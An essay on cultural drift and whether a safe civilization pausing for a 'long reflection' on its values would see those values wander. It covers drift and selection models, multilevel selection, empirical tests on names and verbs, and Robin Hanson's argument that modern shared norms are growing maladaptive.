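# Cultural drift when competitive selection is weakened

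## What drift means and why a safe civilization might face it

Cultural evolution is change in what people believe, value and do, as they copy one another and some variants spread more than others. Cultural drift, in the broad sense, is the part of that change that is not guided by the need to survive or by good reasons. The idea has become important in a dispute about humanity's very long-term future. Some thinkers propose that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should pause to work out what is worth valuing before it does anything irreversible. Critics reply that a safe civilization without rivals would have nothing to correct its mistakes, so its values would drift.

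Suppose a civilization has ended war and famine and has no rivals. It could launch starships, but it gives itself ten thousand years to settle its values first. At the start, most people believe that a proper family has two children and that having none is nobody else's business. Hundreds of generations later, nearly everyone believes something else, perhaps that each person owes the world four children or that creating a new person is always wrong. They are as sure of this as their ancestors were of the old norm. They will consider their values better whichever way the change went, so their own judgment cannot show whether those values improved or only changed.

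### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for such a pause is the long reflection, whose chief advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill imagines a humanity that has cut the risk of extinction "to basically zero" and has far better technology and knowledge than ours. Perhaps ten billion people then spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) makes this debate the middle phase of a plan. Humanity first reaches "existential security", meaning that the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards sets about fulfilling its potential.

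Nobody has fixed how long the reflection would last. Ord suggests "centuries (or more)", and longer for a decision such as whether to settle other galaxies. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he says it could be "as long as it needs to be". The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years". MacAskill suggested up to a million years in a 2018 interview, and EA Forum's reference entry *Long reflection* cites the writer Wei Dai's figure of "thousands or millions of years". The range matters for drift because a million years leaves room for ten thousand times as many changes of fashion as a century.

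The case for waiting starts from past moral errors. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, on the ground that some people's good life depended on it. MacAskill infers that people today are probably making equally deep mistakes without knowing which ones they are. If so, a civilization that spreads now will spread its mistakes too. On this view, waiting loses little because humanity may last for billions of years. MacAskill likens ten thousand of those years to the few minutes a person should spend thinking before choosing a career.

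Ord writes that progress in most areas need not stop in the meantime, and offers the Renaissance as a model, with its intellectual projects that ran for centuries. People could presumably have families of any size and change their minds about the right one. They would have to avoid any action that "could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of our future trajectory"; Ord's examples include genetic changes to human biology. They would need to wait only until they had enough confidence in the broad shape of what they are aiming at, not until they had a finished moral theory. Ord wants as little lock-in as possible along the way, and suggests that even the commitment to avoid extinction might be a constitutional rule that later generations could overturn, though with great difficulty.

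Settling space is the standard example of a decision worth postponing, because people may be unable to revise it. If a society on Earth came to regret a norm of having ten children, it could drop the norm at home, but it would have no influence over settlers who had already carried it to thousands of stars. Ships would take millions of years to reach other galaxies, so a few more centuries of thought would delay their arrival only slightly.

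Much of the criticism concerns feasibility. Stocker argued in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity could hardly remove the risk of extinction without a world government, enhanced human minds or some other drastic step, which are the choices the reflection ought to examine. Stocker also argued that the pause would not hold, since a group that broke it early might gain the galaxy. The economist Robin Hanson was harsher in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that small choices many people make in step add up, within decades, to practically irreversible changes, and that stopping all such change for centuries would take a far more intrusive government than preventing nuclear war does. Hanson added that the pause would itself change people's values, because they would get used to a static world of discussion, come to see it as ideal, and perhaps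 never end it.

That last objection is about drift, and solving every feasibility problem would not remove it. How serious it is depends on how people acquire their values.

### How people come by their values

People learn most of their values from others. Researchers call this social learning and describe it by its biases, which are regular tendencies in whom or what people copy. A young couple deciding how many children to have might copy couples who seem to be doing well, or they might follow the majority. They might also show prestige bias, which means copying people whom others admire, whether or not the admiration has anything to do with raising children. Conformist bias, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) defines it, is an exaggerated tendency to adopt whatever is most common.

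These habits make sense for someone who cannot work out the best answer alone. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson see copying prestigious people as a way to cope with how hard it often is to tell which behaviors help. But the same habits can spread a norm for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Prestige copying can push a trait to ever greater extremes, much as sexual selection produced the peacock's tail; the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of ever larger mansions. Family size could shrink in the same way. If admired people happen to have one child, a small family becomes a mark of status, and people who want status have even fewer children.

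Conformity can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity within a few generations. Suppose 60 percent of adults favor having two children and 40 percent favor four, and each young person asks three adults at random and adopts the majority answer. The share favoring two rises to about 65 percent in the next generation, 72 percent in the one after, and more than 97 percent in the fifth. If the initial 60 percent had favored four children, that preference would have spread just as quickly. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. Perhaps they would, but conformist copying also produces agreement from almost any starting majority, so agreement alone is weak evidence that they have found the correct view.

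In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson use the kayak to explain why people copy so trustingly. A clever outsider on an Arctic beach with driftwood and sealskins would almost certainly fail to build one. Inuit builders succeeded because they inherited a design that many generations had gradually improved. A young Aleut could try one or two changes to his father's boat, but so few trials would tell him little, so he did best to copy nearly everything. Copying in this way gives people tools that no individual could have invented, but people who accept customs without being able to check them will also accept some harmful ones.

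Boyd and Richerson argue that natural selection could not have removed this cost while keeping the benefit, because a mental filter general enough to deal with boats, marriage and the causes of malaria is bound to be inaccurate. They compare it to the sense of bitterness, which puts people off many poisons but misses others, and puts them off acorns, which are good food after cooking or leaching.

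Values are harder to test than boats. A bad kayak sinks, and the neighbors learn not to copy it. Whether two children or four make for a better life may become clear only after decades, if ever, and a couple cannot try both. Boyd and Richerson count family organization among the customs that people can rarely try out or observe in action, which is why such customs tend to be conservative.

Hanson describes a further problem with abstract values in *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, on Overcoming Bias. People cannot copy these values directly, so they infer them from what others do, and each person infers something a little different. Hanson grants that these errors might cancel out if everyone learned from many independent examples, but people often learn from the same few films and historical events. "Do right by future generations" is therefore harder to pass on intact than "have two children,"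 and a civilization that spends its days on moral philosophy would deal mostly with abstract values.

### Drift, selection and reasons

In evolutionary biology, drift strictly means change that comes from chance in which variants leave copies, when none has an advantage. For example, an island might have twenty couples, ten with a two-child norm and ten with a four-child norm. If the young choose at random which couple to imitate, the next generation may split twelve to eight and the one after that nine to eleven, and eventually one norm will take over by luck.

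Hanson uses "drift" more loosely. A reader on Overcoming Bias quotes his description of cultural drift as selection "becoming much weaker relative to internal drift" in shaping the features that are hard to vary within a culture. Hanson thinks modern societies are already in this condition. In this looser sense, drift includes any change in values that isn't guided by survival pressure or good reasons, even if the change has a steady direction.

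Biologically minded readers have objected. On Memetics (2024), a blog, disputes Hanson's main example, falling fertility. It argues that the ideas behind small families spread through selection rather than chance, because they divert their holders' resources from raising children to spreading the ideas. A commenter on Overcoming Bias likewise saw selection at two levels, where some variants do well within a group while harming the group. Another pointed out that "drift" in the mathematics of random processes means the directional part of the motion, whereas geneticists use it for random change.

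The objectors are right about the vocabulary, but correcting it doesn't remove the worry. Mesoudi (2020) distinguishes cultural selection, in which some variants spread at the expense of others, from biased transformation, in which people alter what they learn in consistent directions. Either process can shift a family norm steadily in one direction without chance playing a part, and the change may not be a good one.

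Norms can also change for reasons. If infant mortality falls, couples who see that nearly every child now survives may decide that two births will give them the family that once took five. The norm changes because of a fact that bears on it, and would have stayed the same without that fact. Couples who go from five births to two because a film star did are not responding to such a fact. In practice the two cases mix, since the star may have offered a good argument and people may have listened because of the star's fame. An evolutionary description doesn't exclude reasons either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with science, where the same events can be described as hypotheses competing for minds or as scientists choosing the theory that explained more. It therefore matters a great deal which features of a value cause it to spread. When a value spreads because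 the arguments for it are sound, cultural selection and good reasoning are the same process described in two ways.

### Adaptive, endorsed, correct

Whether a change is an improvement depends on the standard. A norm is *adaptive* if it helps the culture or lineage that holds it persist and grow. It is *endorsed on reflection* if people would still accept it after ideal reflection, with full information and all the time they needed. It is *correct* in the strict sense if people ought to hold it as a matter of moral fact, whatever anyone concludes. Because many people doubt that there are moral facts, "correct values" often means only the values people would endorse after ideal reflection, so readers need to check which meaning a writer intends. Ord's hopes for the long reflection involve both meanings. He wants it to track the truth or, if there is no truth to find, to reach the best achievable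 compromise.

These standards can conflict sharply. A rule that women must bear eight children, willing or not, could be highly adaptive, but hardly anyone would endorse it on reflection. People might still endorse a one-child norm however carefully they reflected on it, even as their population dwindled away.

A reader on Overcoming Bias asked Hanson by what criterion anyone could call a value maladaptive. He replied that a lineage without adaptive behavior soon ceases to exist, so any other long-term goal for it depends on such behavior. This applies even to a civilization without enemies. If each generation is a tenth smaller than the one before, ten billion people shrink to a single person in about 220 generations, roughly half of the ten thousand years. Survival is necessary for having any values in the long run, but many vile values are compatible with it.

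Another reader asked Hanson, "What if drift is good?" People in 1500 would have been horrified to learn that women would one day vote and own land. The example is a good reason not to treat ancestors' horror as evidence of decline, but their horror isn't evidence of progress either, since aimless change would have horrified them too.

The effect of drift also depends on where a culture starts. In *Culture-Oriented History*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reasons that cultures can vary along many dimensions and that highly adaptive combinations are a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so a well-adapted culture that changes more or less at random will on average become less adapted. The same reasoning applies to correct values only if people start near them, and MacAskill, in arguing for reflection, supposes that they may not. From a bad start, aimless change need not do much harm, but it is very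 unlikely to lead to any particular set of values.

### The worry in numbered premises

In this report, a protected reflection period is any long, safe interval in which a civilization puts off irreversible choices so that it can work out its values. The long reflection is one version. The worry about drift can then be stated as an argument, in which "correct" may have either of its two meanings.

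1. People take most of their values from others, largely by copying the successful, the prestigious and the majority, and can seldom test them.
2. Such copying spreads mistaken values along with sound ones, so values stray unless some corrective force, such as survival, argument or experience, pulls them back.
3. In the past the chief corrective force was selection between cultures: societies whose shared norms served them badly shrank, lost wars or gave way to others.
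4. In a protected reflection period, a civilization without rivals undergoes little or no selection of this kind.
5. No other corrective force, reasoned argument included, would be strong enough to take its place.
6. Values that change without an adequate corrective force are unlikely to arrive at the correct ones.

If all six hold, the civilization should expect to end its ten thousand years with different values and no good reason to think they are better.

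The argument depends most on premise 5. Advocates of the long reflection expect argument to make the corrections, aided by more knowledge and time, and MacAskill suggests ways to steer cultural evolution deliberately. Ord admits to 80,000 Hours that political debate today is nowhere near good enough for this. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, and expects that a public conversation good enough to reach it would take great effort.

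There is also a gap between premises 3 and 6. Selection between cultures pulls norms toward what is adaptive, whereas premise 6 concerns what is correct. If survival never favored correct values, a civilization loses nothing by escaping the struggle for it, and the critic has shown only that safety does not help. To show that safety does harm, the critic has to add something:

7. Selection between cultures pulls values toward the correct ones, or keeps in working order the reasoning by which people find them.

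If premise 7 holds, the pause could be worse than a waste of time, because people who waited ten thousand years could launch their ships with worse values than they had at the start.

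## How chance and selection compete in cultural change

How far a safe civilization's values would wander depends on how strong chance is compared with whatever favors some values over others. Geneticists developed the mathematics for making this comparison in genes, and researchers on culture have adapted it. The mathematics describes drift in the strict sense of pure chance, and with small additions it also gives an idea of how strong a corrective force would have to be.

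### Copying at random

The simplest model of cultural change leaves out preferences. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) describes a population of N individuals, each with one variant of a cultural trait, such as a first name or a pottery design. At each step, N newcomers replace them. Each newcomer copies a random member of the previous generation or, with a small probability, invents a new variant.

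On an island of twenty couples split evenly between two family norms, chance alone makes one norm universal after about 28 generations on average, if nobody invents another. The losing norm cannot return, because nobody is left to copy it. Averaged over many such islands, each norm's share stays at one half. A norm's chance of becoming universal equals its current share, so a norm held by ten couples has a one in two chance, and a norm held by one couple has a one in twenty chance.

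Invention keeps adding new variants. Most soon vanish and a few become very popular, but nobody can predict which. The popular ones have no merits in this model, although a historian looking back would be tempted to explain their success by merit.

Chance matters less in a large population. If ten billion people were split evenly between two norms and copied one another at random, the split would typically move by about a hundredth of a percentage point in 400 generations, or roughly ten thousand years. Luck among individuals therefore doesn't threaten a long reflection unless a small number of people have most of the influence. If everyone instead copied one of a thousand celebrities, and luck alone decided who became a celebrity in each generation, the split would typically move by nearly 30 percentage points over the same period.

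Geneticists define the effective population size as the N that would produce fluctuations as large as the ones they observe. In language, this number may have little to do with how many speakers there are, because social networks are so uneven (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023, *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*). It also depends on how often speakers encounter a word and how long they remember it.

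### Adding an advantage

Now give one norm an edge, s. If s is 0.01, each holder of the norm attracts about 1 percent more copies than a holder of the rival norm, and a negative s means a disadvantage. When a norm starts with a single holder among N, its chance of eventually taking over is approximately

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where e is about 2.718. As s approaches zero, the result approaches 1/N, the chance under pure luck.

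The holders can be whole cultures instead of people. Each culture then has one shared norm, and occasionally a culture disappears and a copy of another takes its place. Suppose one culture adopts a new norm and all the others keep the old one. The table gives the chance that every culture eventually has the new norm.

| Number of cultures | Norm with a 1% disadvantage | Neutral norm | Norm with a 1% advantage |
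|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | practically nil | 0.00001 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Among 100,000 cultures, the harmful norm's chance is less than 1 in 10^800. Among 200, it is about a thirteenth of what luck alone would give. Among five, a slightly harmful norm does almost as well as a slightly helpful one. The results for small numbers of cultures matter because Hanson argues that few independent cultures are left.

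Helpful norms often fail too. Even among 100,000 cultures, a norm with a 1 percent advantage that appears only once has a 2 percent chance of taking over, because bad luck will probably eliminate it while it is still rare. Selection among many cultures therefore removes harmful norms reliably, but a helpful norm usually has to appear repeatedly before it takes over.

Whether selection or chance dominates depends on the product of N and s, ignoring the sign. Selection dominates when the product is far above 1, and chance dominates when it is far below 1. In the three rows of the table, it is 1,000, 2 and 0.05. Selection can therefore still act strongly against very harmful norms when there are few cultures. By the same rough formula, a norm with a 50 percent disadvantage has only about a 1 percent chance of spreading to all cultures when there are five.

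The comparison with genes is weak in several ways. Bravo (2010), in *Cultural commons and cultural evolution*, notes that ideas have vaguer boundaries than genes and that people copy them less faithfully. People can also change their ideas at any age, and a culture can borrow one custom from a neighbor without disappearing. Nobody knows how long a "generation" of cultures lasts, or exactly where one culture stops and the next begins. A society can also use written records to revive a norm it dropped, such as having two children, whereas a gene that dies out is usually gone for good.

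Some of these differences make selection between groups easier for cultures than for genes. Bravo points out that human migrants often adopt the customs of the place they move to. Migrating animals, by contrast, bring their genes with them, which makes groups more alike and weakens selection between them. So the formula gives good reason to think that selection is weaker when there are fewer cultures, but its exact values are not predictions about history.

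### Selection inside a culture and between cultures

A norm can become more common across a group of societies while becoming less common within each one. Suppose there are two villages of 100 people. In the upper village, 80 people follow a norm of sharing grain in bad years, and in the lower village 20 do, so half of all the people share. Because sharers give away grain, they leave fewer children and imitators than non-sharers in both villages. But the upper village survives bad years better, and after one generation it has grown to 120 people while the lower village has shrunk to 80.

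The proportion of sharers has fallen in both villages, to 77 percent in the upper one and 16 percent in the lower one. But it has risen from 50 to 52.8 percent in the whole population, because the village with more sharers grew.

The Price equation, which George Price devised, separates the two effects. Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026), in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, write it as

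Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + ⟨w Δz⟩

Here z is a trait, such as whether a person shares grain, and Δz̄ is the change in its average. Fitness, w, is the number of descendants a person leaves, relative to the average. Zandee and colleagues count both children and imitators as descendants. The covariance Cov(w, z) measures selection, and it is positive when people with more of the trait leave more descendants. The remaining term, transmission, covers differences between descendants' traits and those of their parents or the people they imitated.

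The selection term then splits into a part between groups and an average part within groups:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(w_g, z_g) + ⟨Cov(w_ig, z_ig)⟩

The subscript g marks a group's average, and ig marks an individual in that group. In the villages, the between-group part is +0.06 and the within-group part is −0.032, which add up to +0.028, the rise of 2.8 percentage points. If both villages had been safe from famine and grown equally fast, the between-group part would have been zero, and sharers would have fallen to 46.8 percent.

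Premise 4 of the worry about drift is that a civilization without rivals undergoes little selection between cultures, which means that this part of the equation is close to zero. The remaining parts could still improve values. A change counts as transmission when people hear a sound argument and revise the norm they grew up with, and as selection within the group when they imitate those who argue well. The equation only divides change into parts, so it holds equally when values get worse.

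Zandee and colleagues analyze a simulation in which agents harvest a renewable resource, either with restraint or as fast as they can, and copy neighbors who have grown larger. When each area had its own resource, groups that overharvested ruined their surroundings and died out. During the first half of these runs, selection between groups favored restraint in 96 percent of the time intervals, while selection within groups favored it in only 12 percent. Restraint prevailed, and 98 percent of the runs lasted to the end.

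When all agents drew on a single worldwide resource, every run ended in total collapse, after 123 steps on average. Groups still competed, but a group that used less gained nothing because outsiders took what it left, and selection between groups also mostly favored greed. Competition between groups cannot eliminate a norm that harms them all equally. The agents have no foresight, though, and people who saw the resource shrinking could agree to limit its use.

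Cooney (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model of Cultural Multilevel Selection*, describes earlier simulations by Boyd and coauthors in which cooperation became more common when groups fought more often or when cooperators punished cheats more severely. In these models, peace would therefore remove one support for cooperation, but a society could partly make up for it by punishing cheats more severely.

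Selection between groups is slow. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated its speed from records of how often local groups in New Guinea died out. They concluded that a single beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by this process, or 20 to 40 generations of 25 years. To spread from 10 to 90 percent of groups in that time, a norm would have to give the groups that hold it an advantage of about 11 to 22 percent per generation. With an advantage of 1 percent, it would take about 11,000 years.

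The estimate comes from small groups that often fought, and societies can change faster by imitating a successful neighbor than by being replaced by it. Even so, selection this slow could hardly have corrected norms that changed within a few decades, such as family size in the twentieth century. Little selection would be lost during a reflection of two centuries, but over ten thousand years, ten or twenty such traits could have spread one after another.

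### How connected groups merge

Contact reduces the number of independent cultures. Centola, González-Avella and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily, Cultural Drift and the Co-Evolution of Cultural Groups*, build on a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In his model, simulated people sit on a grid, and each has a list of features such as language, religion and taste in music. The more features two neighbors share, the more likely they are to interact, and when they do, one copies a trait from the other. Neighbors with nothing in common never interact. If each feature can take many values, the grid stops changing once it has divided into separate cultures that no longer interact.

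Small random changes break down the borders between cultures. Occasionally, a person's trait changes by chance to match that of a neighbor across a border. The two can then interact and copy more from each other, and the border gradually disappears. In simulations with 1,024 people on a fixed grid, very rare random changes were enough to merge all the cultures into one.

The single culture that resulted changed slightly from time to time, as a new trait spread through the whole population. With three features and a hundred possible values for each, there are a million possible uniform cultures, none better than another. The simulated population drifted among them, and its members almost always all shared the same culture.

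Centola and colleagues then let people drop a neighbor they had nothing in common with and link to someone else at random. With 20 possible values per feature, everyone still merged. With 100, the network broke into groups with no ties to one another. Random changes kept altering the culture inside each group, but the groups stayed distinct. A member could leave only by losing every trait shared with a neighbor before either copied the other, which is extremely unlikely.

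Bravo doubts that such complete separation exists outside computer models. If people with nothing in common have any chance of interacting, Axelrod's model eventually ends in a single culture. Bravo argues that lasting diversity also needs different ways of making a living, as when herders and farmers share a region but use different resources.

Convergence could still take a very long time. Segovia Martín, Walker and colleagues (2019) simulated groups of 8 to 32 agents in *Network connectivity dynamics affect the evolution of culturally transmitted variants* and found that less connected agents took longer to converge on one variant. Agents converged faster when they preferred higher-quality variants, but they also converged when quality played no part. A civilization that wanted independent opinions at the end of its reflection might therefore have to limit contact between some of its communities,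 which would be hard to combine with a worldwide debate.

### A pull toward a target

None of these models includes a correct answer. The next one does, but it is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented because nobody has measured these quantities for values.

Let a civilization's values be a point on a line, and let x be their distance from the correct values, in either sense of "correct". Each century, random influences push the point around with a variance of 1, so without any correction it typically moves about one unit in a century and ten units in a hundred centuries. A corrective force pulls the point back with strength k. If k is 0.05, the force removes about 5 percent of the remaining gap per century. The civilization starts three units away, a squared error of 9. After t centuries the expected squared error is

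9e^(−2kt) + (1 − e^(−2kt)) / (2k)

The first term is what remains of the original error, and the second is noise that the pull has not yet removed. If k is zero, the expression becomes 9 + t.

| Strength of pull, k | Expected squared error after 100 centuries | The same, if the pull's target is 4 units from the correct values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 109 |
| 0.05 | about 10 | about 26 |
| 0.5 | about 1 | about 17 |

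A civilization that acted at once would have an error of 9. If it waited with no corrective force, its error would be twelve times as large. If it waited with a weak force, its error would still be slightly larger than 9, because the force would remove the original error but about as much new error would accumulate. For the error to be 9 after a long wait, the strength of the force, k, must be about 0.056.

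With a weak pull (k = 0.05), the civilization ends up closer to the correct values than it began in about two thirds of possible histories. The average squared error is still worse, because the remaining third includes some very bad outcomes and squaring gives large misses more weight. Someone who cared only about the odds of improvement would therefore wait, but someone afraid of disaster might not.

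The value of waiting also depends on the starting point. If the original squared error were 100 instead of 9, the weak pull would reduce it to about 10, and waiting would be well worthwhile. So if people today are making moral mistakes as deep as Aristotle's, as MacAskill suspects, the case for reflection is stronger, provided there is some pull. With a strong pull, the civilization doesn't need a hundred centuries, since at k = 0.5 the error is already close to 1 after five.

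A pull toward the wrong target adds the square of the target's distance from the correct values to the average squared error. A target four units away adds 16, however strong the pull is. A stronger pull suppresses more of the noise but holds the civilization more firmly near the wrong values. This would happen if, for instance, people steadily gained status by defending impressive but false views.

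A force that pulls values toward a somewhat wrong target can still be useful. Suppose argument pulls toward the correct values with strength 0.05, and the need to survive pulls equally hard toward a point four units away. Together they pull with strength 0.1 toward the midpoint, two units from the correct values. The expected squared error is then 9, with 4 from the bias and 5 from the noise, compared with 10 under argument alone. If the survival target were six units away, the error would be 14, and the civilization would be better off without that pressure.

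This suggests a weaker version of premise 7. Losing the pressure to survive can do harm even if that pressure doesn't favor exactly the correct values, because steady pressure toward nearby values also keeps values from wandering. The critic would still have to show that adaptive values are close to the correct ones.

### Looking for drift in records

Researchers studying real records usually treat random copying as a null hypothesis, the explanation to rule out before considering others. Bentley and colleagues compared its predictions with data on first names, ancient pottery and patents. In their simulations, random copying left many rare variants and a few enormously popular ones. This pattern, called a power law, looks like a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

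First names fit the model well. In a sample of 6.3 million Americans from the 1990 census, the frequencies of male and female names both followed power laws, with a steeper slope for female names. The model produces a steeper slope when people invent more variants, and the sample contained 4,275 female names but only 1,219 male ones. Bentley and colleagues used that ratio to predict a difference in slope of 0.13, and the difference in lists of baby names by decade was 0.14.

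The pottery came from early farming settlements along the Merzbach, a river in western Germany, where people lived for more than 400 years from about 5300 BC. The 35 types of decoration also followed power laws. The model predicted different slopes for larger and smaller settlements, but the actual slopes were almost identical. Bentley and colleagues infer that potters along the whole valley copied one another as a single population. This explanation is plausible, but they adopted it after the prediction had failed.

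Patents fit the random-copying model worst. Citations per patent followed a power law only above about ten citations, and the slope was too steep for the simulation to reproduce. Bentley and colleagues suggest that this may be because applicants are required to cite relevant patents. They still conclude that patents change neutrally, because the model predicted differences in slope between groups of patents fairly well. But inventors presumably cite a patent because it is relevant to their own invention. If so, millions of choices made for reasons can produce a pattern that resembles random copying.

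Departures from the null hypothesis of random copying can be informative. Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004), in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, found that random copying explained fifty years of change in the popularity of breeds in the United States, except for large shifts in a few breeds. Guerrero Montero and colleagues report that later work also found departures from drift in baby names, once researchers looked at how quickly the most popular names were replaced.

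Following variants through time gives a stronger test than looking at how common they are at one moment. Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, did this for 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", in American texts from 1810 to 2009. If a form's share goes from v₁ at time t₁ to v₂ at time t₂, the test rescales the change as

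(v₂ − v₁) / √(2v₁(1 − v₁)(t₂ − t₁))

The rescaling is necessary because chance moves a form's share more when the two forms are about equally common and when more time has passed. A rise from 5 to 10 percent therefore counts for more than twice as much as a rise from 50 to 55 percent over the same period. Under pure drift the rescaled changes should average zero, so an average clearly different from zero is evidence of selection.

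Newberry and colleagues found evidence of selection for six verbs. Four were becoming irregular, as "lighted" gave way to "lit", "waked" to "woke", "sneaked" to "snuck" and "dived" to "dove". "Dove" became more common at the same time as "drove", which people used more after the invention of the car. The other two verbs were becoming regular, as "smelled" and "weaved" replaced irregular forms. The researchers estimated that about 30 percent of these six findings could be false positives. For most of the other verbs, chance was enough to explain the change.

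Newberry and colleagues' study of the helping verb "do" suggests how chance and selection can act in sequence. English speakers once asked "Say they?" and later "Do they say?" The researchers could not rule out that "do" spread by chance in questions, but they could rule this out in negative statements and commands, where it rose later and faster. They propose that "do" became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then preferred it elsewhere for consistency. If values change in the same way, an accident early in a long reflection could shape which values people later adopt to be consistent with it.

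Drift was also stronger in rare words than in common ones. No one has tested whether the same is true of values, but by analogy, people might hold more steadily to norms they use every day, such as those about raising children, than to principles for settling galaxies, which they would discuss often but never apply.

### Different causes, the same pattern

The results for individual verbs often depend on how the texts are grouped into periods. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis with periods of different lengths. Most groupings again showed selection in a few verbs, usually three to seven, but not always the same ones. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" showed selection in most groupings, and about ten verbs never did.

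Guerrero Montero and colleagues used a more accurate method on the same verbs and found that selection had most likely driven the changes in ten of them. These included "burn" and "spill", for which Newberry and colleagues had found that chance was a sufficient explanation. In all these studies, chance could account for many of the changes, but this doesn't establish that it did, since weak selection in a noisy record looks like no selection. For "knit", Newberry and colleagues estimated the product of N and s at 1.67, too low for the test to detect, whereas for "lit" it was about 30. A norm with a 1 percent disadvantage among 200 cultures has a product of 2. The disadvantage would greatly reduce its chance of taking over, yet someone watching its progress might well mistake it for a neutral norm.

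Grouping can also mislead in the opposite direction. Newberry and colleagues show that averaging pure drift over a few long periods can produce a smooth S-shaped curve, which linguists often take as a sign that something favored the new form. Archaeologists face a similar difficulty because a layer of broken pots may have built up over generations. Madsen (2012), in *Neutral Cultural Transmission in Time Averaged Archaeological Assemblages*, simulated such deposits and found that the standard tests too often reject random copying even when it was the only process at work.

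Opposing forces can also cancel out. Madsen points out that when some people in a population favor whatever is common and others favor whatever is new, the totals can look as if everyone had copied at random. Bentley and colleagues add that selection whose direction keeps changing is often indistinguishable from drift. For example, parents might choose small families in hard decades and large ones in good decades, each time for sound reasons, but the record could look like random change.

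A neutral result also applies only to the variants that people used. Bentley and colleagues stress that chance changes in the popularity of existing names don't imply that any imaginable name would do as well. Parents may be indifferent between Emma and Olivia and still refuse to call a child Arsenic. Moral fashions might similarly drift within limits that people have good reasons to keep.

Evidence of selection does not show what caused it. In the method of Guerrero Montero and colleagues, s combines everything that makes a form spread steadily, including prestige, ease of pronunciation and official decisions. Their analysis identified with good accuracy when Spanish spelling reforms took effect, without using the known dates, but identifying a reform as the cause required knowledge of Spanish history. Similarly, a steady rise in support for a moral view in surveys would rule out pure chance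 but would not show whether people had followed an argument or a celebrity.

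## Hanson's argument that shared values are becoming maladaptive

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, argues that selection between cultures used to be strong enough to outweigh chance and fashion but no longer is. He thinks the modern world's shared norms have probably been growing maladaptive (harmful to the culture's own survival) for a long time. He is describing the present, when societies still face wars and rivals. A civilization in a protected reflection period would have even less selection pressure to keep its norms from drifting.

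### Four conditions, three centuries apart

In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson pictures each culture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cultures inside one region of this space prosper and multiply, while those outside it shrink and die. Hanson says the first function of natural selection is to stop things from getting worse, though people tend to think of it as a way of making them better. The region moves as technology and circumstances change, and some cultures have to stay inside it so that their descendants can replace those that drift out.

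Whether this works depends on how many cultures there are, how much being outside the region harms them, how fast the region moves, and how fast the cultures themselves drift. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), Hanson compares these conditions to a car's speed, the bends in the road and the grip of the tires, which make the car crash if enough of them are bad at once.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
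| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures under one elite monoculture |
| Selection pressure | Frequent war, famine and epidemics | Wealth, health and peace, so cultures rarely die |
| Change in the environment | Population doubles in about 1,000 years | World economy doubles in under 20 years |
| Change from within | Cultures try to stay as they are | Activists and youth movements look for things to change |

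Hanson describes a peasant culture as perhaps a thousand people living in and around one village. They mostly supplied their own needs and paid taxes to an empire that took little interest in their marriage customs. Nation-states later merged such villages by force, giving them one language, one set of measures and one market. Hanson's example is France in the late nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, the world's elites converged too. He finds that ambitious young people from any country are now eager to show him that they would fit easily into any international organization.

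Countries still differ in food, clothes and holidays, but Hanson thinks these differences hardly affect which cultures last. His interviewer objected that religious and conservative people have more children than others, so some deep variety remains. Hanson answered that even ten deeply different cultures would be very few compared with hundreds of thousands.

The First World War destroyed the Austrian empire and suppressed parts of its culture, but Hanson sees few such cases since. The main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

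*Our Big Oops* probably exaggerates how well the old system worked. Hanson writes that neighbors "quickly" replaced a peasant culture that became maladaptive, whereas Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated from New Guinea evidence that selection between groups needs 500 to 1,000 years to spread one beneficial trait. That pace might have been enough when circumstances took a thousand years to change substantially, but it is far too slow when the economy doubles within a generation. The third condition alone may therefore have been enough to make this kind of selection fail, even if the villages and famines of 1700 had remained.

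Hanson dates the change in the fourth condition to about 1900, when modernists in art, literature and politics began to seek cultural change deliberately. High schools then gathered young people away from adult workplaces, and they formed their own movements. In surveys Hanson has run, the young eventually win at least three quarters of the conflicts between young and old. He would welcome this if youth movements responded to their society's failures to adapt, but he thinks they respond to other things.

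Independent evidence suggests that attitudes to change were once very different. Stefanski (2026), in *When "Innovator" Was an Insult Rather Than a Compliment*, describes a 1548 proclamation that threatened the English with prison for changing church ceremonies without authorization. An analysis of more than 23,000 books suggests that resistance to new ideas in the West declined gradually. Countries where resistance declined earlier or further usually produced more notable scientists and inventors.

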